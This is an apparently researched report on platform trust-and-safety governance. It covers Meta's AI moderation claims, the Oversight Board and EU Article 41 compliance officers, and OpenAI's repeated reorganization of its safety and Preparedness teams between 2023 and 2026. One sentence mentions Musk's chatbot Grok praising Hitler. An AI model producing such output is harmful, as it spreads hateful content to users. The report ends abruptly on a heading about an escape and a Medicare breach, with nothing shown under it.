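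But Meta didn't say whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals or also includes violations that reviewers missed. It also didn't say how many posts it tested, in which languages, or who decided the right answers. In August it had made a much larger claim, that wrong review decisions had fallen by more than 60%, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). The two figures may well measure different things, for example a change over time and a direct comparison with humans.

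The employees' complaints and Meta's numbers could both be accurate. One employee worried that AI makes mistakes on a greater scale because it works faster than people. Even with 13% fewer mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes rises if Meta makes more than about 15% more decisions. Averages can also hide worse results for smaller groups of users. In a hypothetical case, humans get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, and English makes up 80% of the work. If AI cut the error rate to 7.5% in English but raised it to 13.5% in other languages, the overall rate would fall to 8.7%. That matches Meta's 13% improvement, but people who post in other languages would face more mistakes.

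Tonneau and colleagues conclude that removing human review leaves more hate online and takes down more legitimate speech. On their sample of tweets, no automated system could find most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless posts. Many of the errors involved tweets that were rude but didn't attack a protected group, or that quoted hate to discuss it. The systems did worst in non-European languages, which fits what Meta's employees said.

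That conclusion may be too strong for Meta in late 2026. The most capable model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, has since been overtaken, and the researchers used it without examples of correct decisions or further training. Meta can train its systems on its own past decisions and give them far more context about an account. The researchers also treated the human annotators' labels as correct, so the study could not have shown an AI outperforming people even if one did. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so some apparent AI errors reflect disagreement about what hate speech is.

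The change can also be defended as humane, because reviewers spend their days looking at some of the worst material people produce, and many suffer for it. The journalist Charles Arthur, whom Heer quotes, noted the awkward position of critics who object both when Meta traumatizes its moderators and when it replaces them with software. The stronger complaint is that too few people may be left to catch the software's mistakes. In June, people still normally handled appeals, but if teams have shrunk by half or more, a right to appeal may offer little protection.

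### TikTok's cuts

TikTok also cut safety staff in two consecutive years, with less explanation. The first round, in February 2025, included at least a dozen people in Singapore. At the time, the department reported to the head of operations. The Straits Times reported a second round in July 2026 in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report of about 300 job losses in Dublin. Staff in Malaysia also lost their jobs. TikTok didn't say how many safety jobs it had cut in total, and adding up the reported numbers wouldn't give that total, because some of the cuts in Indonesia that month were in the technology unit of TikTok's shopping business.

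A spokesperson said TikTok was "centralizing portions of our workforce within key operating hubs". This seems to refer to offices rather than the reporting line, since TikTok already had a single safety department. Moving that department into fewer offices may save money, but it can also lose people who know a country's language and politics. The company did not blame the July layoffs on AI, although it said it would keep using new technology to improve safety.

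In August 2026, the separate company that now runs TikTok in the United States announced that it would close its Nashville office, which housed part of its moderation team, and lay off 250 people (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). It gave no details about the effect on moderation and declined to comment on whether it would replace the lost capacity. A month earlier, it had published its first enforcement report, which counted more than 8.4 million removed videos. There is no earlier figure from the same company to compare this with.

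### Data that could test the companies' claims

Meta could settle much of the argument about its AI by giving the same random sample of posts to the AI and its human reviewers, and having outside experts judge the posts without knowing what either had decided. It would then need to publish wrongful removals and missed violations separately, by language and rule. A few hundred clear cases in English wouldn't be enough, because employees say the problems are in nuanced cases and other languages.

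Meta's rollout also allows a comparison, because the company is replacing human review with AI faster for some types of content than for others. If the share of appeals that succeed rises for the types handed to AI but not for the rest, the AI is probably responsible. Appeals data leave out people who never complain, and they become less useful if Meta cuts the staff who decide appeals, so they should only supplement a random sample.

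The missing figure for X is total views of hateful posts, month by month, from before the takeover. Outsiders could check Musk's claim if they had view counts for a random sample of posts, without relying on the company's list of 300 terms for toxic tweets. For TikTok, the most useful additions would be moderator numbers by language and response times from before and after each round of layoffs.

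Independent researchers could also repeat the snapshot that Tonneau and colleagues used, once before a change and once after, but they would have to label many tweets. Only about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a random sample of 30,000 would contain fewer than 90. To detect a fall in the removal rate from 20% to 15%, researchers would need roughly 900 hateful tweets from each period, which means labeling more than 300,000 tweets each time. Software that selects likely hateful tweets could reduce the labeling considerably, provided that people also check a sample of the tweets it doesn't select.

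Access to data is the harder problem. Researchers lost free academic access to X's data around September 2023, according to Gayo Avello, who doubts that anyone could do such a study now. Regulators, unlike researchers, can demand data from platforms. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. Australia got its staffing and response figures from a single legal notice, and regulators could use a similar notice to ask Meta or TikTok for error rates as well.

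## Independent boards and legally protected compliance officers

X's owner could cut safety staff, loosen the rules and restore banned accounts, and nobody inside the company could stop him. Some platforms have tried to limit their executives' control by asking outsiders for advice or promising to obey an outside board. European Union law also requires the largest platforms to appoint compliance officers who have some protection from their managers.

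These arrangements differ most in what they can compel a company to do. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, though the last two are hard to rank because an Oversight Board ruling determines what happens to one post, while a compliance head can raise concerns about the whole company but can't decide how it responds.

| Arrangement | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
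| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | Nothing | A meeting, or an answer to its advice |
| Oversight Board recommendations | A public reply from Meta within 60 days | Adoption |
| EU dispute settlement bodies | Good-faith participation by the platform | Acceptance of the result |
| Oversight Board rulings | Removal or restoration of a particular post | A change in the rule behind the decision |
| Compliance head under EU law | A hearing before the provider's management body | A change to a product, or a delay |

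### Twitter's advisory council

Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. About 100 civil rights, human rights and other organizations volunteered advice on its policies and products, but they had no decision-making authority and did not review individual disputes, according to Michigan Public's *Musk's Twitter has dissolved its Trust and Safety Council* (2022).

The *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), signed by sixteen former members, says that after Musk bought the company, Twitter did not consult the full council and repeatedly rescheduled its meetings. On December 8, 2022, three members resigned and said publicly that users' safety was declining. Musk amplified critics who accused the council of neglecting child sexual exploitation, and the three became targets of online abuse. On December 12, Twitter dissolved the council by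 email, less than an hour before it was due to meet.

Musk's supporters blamed the council's members for how much Twitter spent on fighting child exploitation, but the council had no say in that spending. Patricia Cartes, who had set the council up for Twitter, said that its end meant "no more checks and balances". That seems to overstate the power of a body that Twitter could ignore, though its members may well have talked staff out of some bad ideas. There is no public count of how much of the council's advice Twitter followed. The dissolution also can't explain the rise in hate speech on the platform, which had begun earlier, in October.

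### Who pays for the Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has more power. Its members come from outside the company and review Meta's decisions about particular posts. It issued its first rulings in January 2021. Under the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta pays into a trust and cannot take the money back. Meta also selects the trustees. The Board's existing members approve new members by majority vote, and the individual trustees then formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, and they may not interfere in cases.

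This gives members good protection from Meta in any one dispute. But Meta decides whether to add money, and under the bylaws it will use the trust's annual reports to decide how much. Meta provided $130 million at the start and $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Accounts of the next round differ. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) mentions a $30 million contribution to keep the Board running through 2027, while Reuters describes a commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years.

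*Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (Platformer, April 2026) reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signaled more cuts, and might stop funding it after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board. The next month, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza announced new money to cover operations through 2028, which Reuters put at $13 million. If that money pays for one extra year, it is less than half of $30 million.

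Other customers would make the Board less dependent on Meta. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the Board wants to work with AI companies, but that this would require changes to its legal documents, which Meta has not acted on. So Meta controls the Board's long-term budget and has some control over whether anyone else can contribute to it.

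### What the rulings bind Meta to do

A ruling binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Meta has seven days to remove or restore the post. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on those only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity.

In its best-known ruling, in May 2021, the Board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Trump after the attack on the Capitol but rejected an indefinite suspension because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook settled on two years. The Board had made the company's top executives explain a decision about a politician under written rules, which employees had failed to get them to do over the looting post.

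The Oversight Board can decide only a small fraction of the cases it receives. In 2024 it received 558,235 cases and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600. Of those decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board uses when Meta has already admitted its mistake and reversed its original decision.

In another chapter, *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, Gowder asks why Meta would obey a ruling it disliked. He says the company must stand to lose more by disobeying than by obeying. A court might punish Meta for breaking its contract with the Board, or users and politicians might punish it, but Gowder doubts that either threat is reliable. He still thinks the Board can help in a few high-stakes cases, partly because executives can blame it for an unpopular decision that follows the rules. Facebook had paid Gowder to co-write a report on oversight institutions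 while it was designing the Board.

The Board is much less suited to small cases that matter only in large numbers, and Facebook's reporting line seems to have done most damage in those cases. When Kaplan's staff cancelled strikes against right-wing publishers in 2020, the Board had not yet started work. It probably wouldn't have seen those cases anyway, because a publisher has no reason to appeal the removal of its own strike.

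The Board also depends on Meta for facts. It can ask for more information about a case, but Meta may decline if it considers the information unnecessary, too difficult to provide or legally sensitive. Gowder cites a journalist's allegation that Meta lied to the Board about cross-check, its program of extra review for prominent accounts.

### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. These recommendations could affect far more posts than its rulings do, but Meta doesn't have to follow them.

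The Board's annual report says that 74% of its 317 recommendations up to August 2025 were implemented, in progress or already part of Meta's work. Published information showed that Meta had implemented only about a third, 60 in full and 47 in part. Another 89 were in progress. Meta said that it had implemented 47 more, or was already doing what they asked, but published no evidence. It had declined, omitted or reframed another 72. (These categories add up to 315, so two recommendations are unaccounted for.) MediaPost therefore counted unfinished work as implemented when it reported that Meta had implemented about 75%.

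Meta's later figures also show that most recommendations were unfinished. Of 89 recommendations in the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta listed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term. It planned no further updates on the other two.

Some of the recommendations that Meta finished implementing had measurable effects. The Board had complained about slow responses to Trusted Partners, a network of outside organizations that warn Meta about dangerous posts. Between the second quarters of 2022 and 2024, the share of their cases that Meta resolved within five days rose from 69% to 81%, even though the partners sent four times as much content. This is one of the few enforcement outcomes that anyone has linked to outside oversight, though it measures only speed.

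The Board also persuaded Meta to stop removing nearly every post that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people Meta had designated as dangerous. Meta had removed more content for that word than for any other. After the change, the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Wrongful removals probably fell, but news from the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word, and the Board's comparison had no control group.

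Meta has not carried out an Oversight Board recommendation that would have helped outsiders judge its election work. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure whether its election efforts were effective, and to publish the results. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta still had no such public metrics. Its statement followed Meta's mistaken removal of a US protest group's Instagram account and restrictions on the ad accounts of Brazil's president. The Board said that Meta's own error-prevention systems should have caught the mistaken removal.

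### Whether Meta consulted the Board in January 2025

Meta did not consult its Oversight Board before ending US fact-checking and loosening its hate speech rules in January 2025, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. Board co-chair Michael McConnell said the hate speech change "actually came as a surprise to us", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision*.

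In the Board's first public response, *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*, four co-chairs welcomed the new approach to fact-checking and looked forward to Kaplan's leadership. A note above their statement said that Meta had announced further changes that morning. The co-chairs may have known about the fact-checking decision in advance but not about the other changes. By April the Board complained that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

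Meta had not broken any promise to the Board, because the bylaws allow the company to ask for advice on a policy but don't require it to. The Board can overrule Meta's decision on a hateful post, but it has no say when Zuckerberg rewrites the rule that covers millions of such posts.

Later that year, Meta did ask for advice on which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes abroad. Community Notes, which replaced fact-checking in the US, lets users write corrections to one another's posts. In March 2026 the Board urged caution in countries with conflict, high polarization or organized disinformation. Meta replied in *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that it was "implementing in part".

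Meta then began tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. The International Fact-Checking Network said this disregarded the Board's advice, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. But users can't see the notes during the tests, and Meta has kept its fact-checkers there for now, so the launch will show more about the Board's influence than the tests do.

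An article in Just Security cites the same advice as evidence that the Board can check Meta "to a meaningful extent". That may be true of how fast and where Meta expands Community Notes, but Meta had already chosen the program before it asked for advice.

### Dispute bodies under European law

*The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) criticizes the Oversight Board's limited independence and narrow jurisdiction, and prefers the dispute settlement bodies that national regulators certify under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Users can challenge a platform's decision before one of these bodies, and the platform must take part in good faith.

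Certification doesn't give these bodies more power, though it may well make them more legitimate. Under Article 21 of the DSA they cannot impose a binding settlement, so the Board that Meta created has more authority over a single post than they do under European law. They also struggle to get evidence. The Appeals Centre, one of these bodies, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts.

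### Article 41, clause by clause

The DSA also reaches inside companies. Article 41 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it covers most of what a reporting line controls:

- **Separation from operations.** The company must have a compliance function that is independent of its operational functions. The function needs enough authority, stature and resources to do its job, though the article sets no minimum budget or headcount.
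- **Access.** The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the provider's "management body". The head may warn that body about breaches of the law or about serious risks, such as harm to minors or to elections.
- **Protection from removal.** Nobody can remove the head without the management body's prior approval.
- **Tasks.** Compliance officers check that the company identifies its risks and takes reasonable steps to reduce them. They also oversee its yearly outside audit, advise staff and cooperate with regulators.
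- **Duties of the management body.** Its members must protect the function's independence, approve the company's risk policies at least once a year and give risk management enough time and resources.

If these rules had applied to Twitter in 2020, a compliance head who shared the safety policy team's fears about coded incitement could have bypassed Del Harvey and Vijaya Gadde and raised them at the top of the company. Harvey's refusal would still have stood unless someone there overruled it, because the article protects compliance heads who report bad news but doesn't give them a veto.

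A product chief can't fire the head of compliance without the management body's approval, but this rule doesn't protect a compliance head who has angered the management body itself. EU data protection law goes further for data protection officers by forbidding companies to dismiss or penalize them for doing their job.

The management body may also not be the one that makes the important decisions. Article 41 refers to the management body of the "provider", which for Facebook and Instagram in the EU is Meta's Irish subsidiary. Its compliance head can have direct access to directors in Dublin but none to Zuckerberg. This matters less for decisions that Meta makes in Ireland, such as those about EU products and data, than for those it makes in California, such as its January 2025 changes.

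### Have compliance officers changed anything?

The best evidence would be a case in which a compliance head warned the management body and the company then changed course. No such case seems to be public, but companies have little reason to publicize a warning from their own staff, so some may exist.

The yearly audits cover Article 41, and auditors can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month. But the platform pays the auditor. An auditor can also easily confirm that the head of compliance reports to the right people, but it is much harder to find out whether those people ever listen.

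Enforcement cases are better evidence about the regulator than about compliance officers. X was subject to Article 41 when it committed the transparency breaches for which it was fined €120 million, so having a compliance function evidently doesn't guarantee compliance. In November 2026 Meta settled a DSA case without a fine by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). This change could bring in reports that users would otherwise have abandoned. The possibility of a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover is enough to explain the change, though the compliance staff may have helped persuade their colleagues.

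Monitoring by an outside group suggests that the law has had mixed results for users. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* found that platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal hate speech that expert organizations reported through special channels. For ordinary users' reports, Facebook took a median of 41 days to reach a decision. TikTok took half an hour but left up nearly 80% of the content. The monitors decided what counted as illegal, and TikTok may have disagreed in good faith. However, a company that wanted to meet a duty to respond promptly while removing little would produce similar numbers.

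### Paperwork or indifference?

In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, law professors Citron and Waldman (2026) argue that trust and safety is turning into compliance work rather than collapsing, despite the layoffs. Citron has advised technology companies for years, and Waldman has studied how they translate laws into routines. In their account, staff once worked with outsiders to make platforms safer and now produce paperwork.

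They describe a shift in the question staff ask. A safety specialist asks how to reduce abuse, while a compliance specialist asks how to satisfy the law. The answers can be the same, but asking how to satisfy the law invites "creative lawyering and avoidance". Vendors that sell compliance tools then spread the same procedures from company to company. Platformer's Casey Newton makes a related complaint, that the DSA helped turn an idealistic field into "a dull compliance regime" in Europe while platforms relaxed in the United States.

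In *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (2025), Dean Jackson, who investigated social media for the January 6th Committee, replied to a draft of Citron and Waldman's article. Jackson finds it odd to associate self-governance with real results in a year when Zuckerberg loosened Meta's hate speech rules and Musk's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. He thinks the recent harms come from companies that don't care about the consequences and have little to do with too much compliance. He adds that fear of regulation drove many of the field's best achievements, and that Citron and Waldman's own proposal for a law against intimate image abuse would also require a lot of procedure.

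Jackson better explains what happened at X and Meta. Musk did not cut four-fifths of Twitter's safety engineers to comply with a law. Meta ended fact-checking in the United States, where its legal duties are lightest, and was more cautious elsewhere. If compliance were the main cause, the decline should have been worst in Europe.

Citron and Waldman may still be right about what happens to a safety team after a law takes effect. TikTok's quick, mostly negative answers fit their account, and so would a compliance head who files every risk assessment on time and never delays a product. The two sides also agree more than their exchange suggests. Citron and Waldman want a union for trust and safety workers, and Jackson calls that part of the article exciting, though he doubts it is achievable in the current political climate. A union could protect staff who disagree with a chief executive, which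 neither an advisory council nor Article 41 does very well.

### Evidence from banks

No major platform is known to have had its head of trust and safety report to the board of directors. Banks have tried something similar with chief risk officers, who watch whether colleagues are taking too much risk and so have to frustrate people whose pay depends on growth. Some of these officers report directly to the board, and others report to the chief executive.

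Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared the two arrangements in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. They started with 372 US banks and measured stock returns and return on equity during the 2007–2008 crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better, which in those years meant losing less. Conventional signs of good governance, such as a more independent board, were mostly either unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

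Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 large US bank holding companies. They scored the strength and independence of each company's risk function, using measures that included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with less exposure to extreme losses and higher profits in the next.

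The longer period matters because a cautious bank will look good in a crash but might have looked timid in the preceding boom. The index also fits Spencer Stuart's view that a safety leader's authority can matter as much as the reporting line, though it doesn't show which of its components accounted for the results.

Both studies are limited because banks chose these structures themselves. A cautious board might give its risk officer direct access and also refuse to buy risky mortgages, so the reporting line could appear to reduce risk when the board's caution was the cause. Ellul and Yerramilli use earlier scores, which helps to rule out banks strengthening their risk function in response to losses, but a cautious culture can last for decades and affect both the risk function and the losses.

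Banks and platforms also differ in who bears the harm. A bank's shareholders lose money when it takes too much risk, so its directors have good reason to listen to a risk officer. When a platform spreads incitement, most of the harm falls on people other than its shareholders, and directors who hear about it may do nothing. We therefore can't use the size of the effects at banks, measured in stock returns and loan losses, to estimate how much hate speech or incitement a similar change would prevent at a platform.

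Article 41 could in principle avoid the problem of choice, because it imposes the same structure on every company that reaches 45 million users, whether careful or careless. Researchers could compare platforms just above that threshold with those just below it. But the audits, the risk assessments and the Commission's direct supervision begin at the same threshold, so any of these might explain a difference between the two groups.

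## How OpenAI's safety teams were reorganized, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI changed its safety teams or their leaders at least eleven times between July 2023 and August 2026. It often announced these changes to staff but not to the public, and one became known weeks later through a LinkedIn post.

| Date | What changed | Who led the work before | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | OpenAI replaces its trust and safety team | Dave Willner | Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness |
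| May 2024 | Superalignment ends | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | The wider research organization |
| July 2024 | Preparedness changes head | Aleksander Mądry | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness ends | Miles Brundage | Other departments, including the chief economist's |
| Late 2024 | Safety Systems changes head | Lilian Weng | Johannes Heidecke |
| March–April 2025 | Preparedness loses its head | Candela | Several teams |
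| February 2026 | Mission Alignment ends | Joshua Achiam | Other teams |
| February 2026 | Preparedness gets a new head | No publicly known head | Dylan Scandinaro |
| March 2026 | The chief executive gives up direct oversight of safety | Sam Altman | Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| July 2026 | Safety merges with research | Heidecke | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness loses its single head | Scandinaro | Separate leads for each risk, under Jain |

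### Three teams in place of one

Dave Willner stepped down as OpenAI's head of trust and safety in July 2023. By December the company had stopped looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which summarized a report by The Information. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, and Preparedness tested them for dangerous capabilities. Superalignment studied how to ensure that AI systems more capable than people act as people intend.

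Platforms have mostly moved the other way, toward one safety team with one head. But OpenAI was also expanding its safety work when it gave up having a head of trust and safety, so "split" is slightly misleading. A trust and safety team would not normally do alignment research or test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. In a statement for Britain's AI safety summit that autumn, OpenAI described Preparedness as an addition to the work that Safety Systems already did.

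### Teams that ended after their leaders left

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in mid-2023, it pledged the team a fifth of its computing power. The team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Its leaders included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, but his seniority apparently helped no more than Nick Clegg's did when he asked for child-safety staff at Facebook.

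Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's public criticism of the company's priorities. OpenAI then moved the remaining superalignment researchers into its wider research organization.

Aaron Holmes of The Information thought critics had good reason to be skeptical, partly because the new structure seemed to give more power directly to chief executive Sam Altman. OpenAI had just created a board safety committee, but Altman was one of its four members. But several AI safety experts told Holmes that separating the superalignment team from other research might have been a problem all along, because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. The same attitude arose between Facebook's Civic Integrity and News Feed teams.

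Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage did not say where the rest of the staff would go. A chief economist could sensibly take over research on AI's economic effects, but is unlikely to tell Altman that the company isn't ready for its own models.

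Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. This is one former employee's count, and it doesn't include people who worked on ordinary misuse. He said people were "individually giving up", which suggests that most chose to leave.

OpenAI ended three teams (trust and safety, Superalignment and AGI Readiness) after their leaders had left, which makes it hard to tell whether the departures caused the closures. Executives who lose interest in a team may drive its leader out, but a company can also lose a leader for other reasons and find that nobody else wants to run the team. OpenAI was withholding computing power from Superalignment while both its leaders were still there, which points to a loss of interest in that case.

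### Three heads of Preparedness

The Preparedness team outlasted Superalignment but had trouble keeping a leader. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set up the team, but in July 2024 OpenAI moved him to reasoning research and told staff this was a "bigger role". A person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job didn't look nearly as prominent.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Mądry, while the researcher Tejal Patwardhan managed much of the team's daily work. Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* named only Patwardhan, so outsiders could easily have thought at first that Patwardhan was in charge. A former senior employee later told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, Mądry's influence did not come with the job, and Candela would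 have had to build his own.

Candela left the job in spring 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team, and announced the move on LinkedIn about three weeks later. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of OpenAI's safety framework. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had spread preparedness work over several teams, with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee under Sandhini Agarwal, handling governance.

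The next publicly known head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about five months. None of the three heads lasted a year. Between autumn 2023 and the end of July 2026, as models became far more capable, Preparedness had no publicly known head for about 10 of the 33 months.

One former employee wrote to Obsolete that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. A safety team may still do good work amid that confusion, but employees who are worried about a model won't know whom to tell.

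Some signs suggest that safety work slipped around the time Candela left. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. It had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, which did call it a frontier model. OpenAI's spokesperson said its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the accounts of reduced testing weren't very fair.

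But Google had not yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people then considered the most capable model. Competition between the labs can explain both companies' lapses, while Candela's departure could explain only OpenAI's.

### Safety moves under research

In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI described the change as routine restructuring for a fast-growing company, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026).

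OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and much of the team's work was explaining that mission to staff and the public. Disbanding the team probably did little to reduce OpenAI's safety testing. Some press accounts describe it as the successor to Superalignment, which makes its end look worse than it probably was.

OpenAI's firing of a top safety executive that February may have mattered more. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal story mentioned in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". We can't tell which account is right without more evidence. Whatever the real reason, the firing may have made other staff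 more cautious about opposing a launch.

In March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on fundraising, supply chains and data centers, The Information reported. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) had announced wider responsibilities for him a year earlier.

Four months later Chen merged safety with research, telling staff in a memo obtained by Wired's Maxwell Zeff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, the head of alignment and a vice president of research, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became the team's interim head under Glaese. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness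 at that point.

Chen said OpenAI made the change because it was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct influence on models, products and launches. Meta made much the same case for embedding safety work in product teams. Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

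Chen's description of the problem partly supports the critics. If release cycles have become much shorter, safety staff have less time to test each model and more reason to ask for a delay. Better coordination can save time by finding problems sooner, but when a serious problem turns up just before a launch, someone still has to argue for a delay. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, and so has reasons to want both the launch and the delay. A background in alignment may help, though nobody outside OpenAI has seen how Glaese settles such conflicts.

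The changes also put more managers between safety staff and the chief executive. Before March, Altman oversaw safety directly. By August, the person leading work on biological risks reported to Jain, who reported to Glaese. If Glaese reports to Chen and Chen to Altman, a warning from the biological risks lead passes through Jain, Glaese and Chen before reaching Altman.

On the other hand, a short reporting line to the top helps only if the person there wants to listen. Altman has said he doesn't feel much in tune with traditional work on AI safety, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. Safety staff might be better off reporting to a research chief who reads the test results than to a chief executive busy with data centers.

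Several other safety leaders left that summer. Achiam resigned in July after nine years, and so did Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group the year before. The company's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. One person told Axios that insiders saw the summer's executive departures as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*). It isn't clear whether they meant the safety leaders too or only the commercial executives who left at the same time.

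### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the summary in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI divided the team's responsibilities among existing groups, assigning cybersecurity and biological risks to different ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

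An OpenAI spokesperson then denied the central claim, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. Engadget rewrote its story as *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and apologized for the error. It now understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team.

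The Next Web kept its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and put the denial above it. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts agree that OpenAI still does preparedness work and that senior staff each take responsibility for a different risk. They also agree that Scandinaro no longer runs the work as a whole but is still at the company, where he studies the implications of AI that improves itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

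They disagree about whether those senior staff still form a team. This is partly a dispute about wording, like Facebook's insistence that it "didn't dissolve" Civic Integrity. Even if OpenAI kept the name, the staff and a weekly meeting, someone whose boss was gone could reasonably say that the team no longer existed.

How the risk leads work together would be easier to check than whether the word is right. If they share a budget and assess each new model together, OpenAI's description is fair. If each works inside a separate group and they meet only when Jain calls them together, the Financial Times is closer to the truth. The Next Web's original article said that decisions now lay with people inside "the teams shipping the product", but that doesn't fit well with a reporting line to the head of safety.

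No longer having a single head could matter even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Suppose a model scores just below the danger thresholds for both hacking and self-improvement. Each lead could truthfully report that the model had passed, yet the two abilities together might be more dangerous than either result suggests. Scandinaro's job included looking for such combinations. Jain can do it too, but also has to run all of OpenAI's other safety work.

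OpenAI had already spread preparedness work over several teams in April 2025, so the arrangement is also less new than the headlines suggested. The company may have partly rebuilt the central team when it hired Scandinaro, then returned to the earlier arrangement five months later. Until the August denial, OpenAI had not publicly said which executive the preparedness staff reported to, so it is impossible to say whether Preparedness moved closer to Altman or further away.

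### The escape and the Medicare breach

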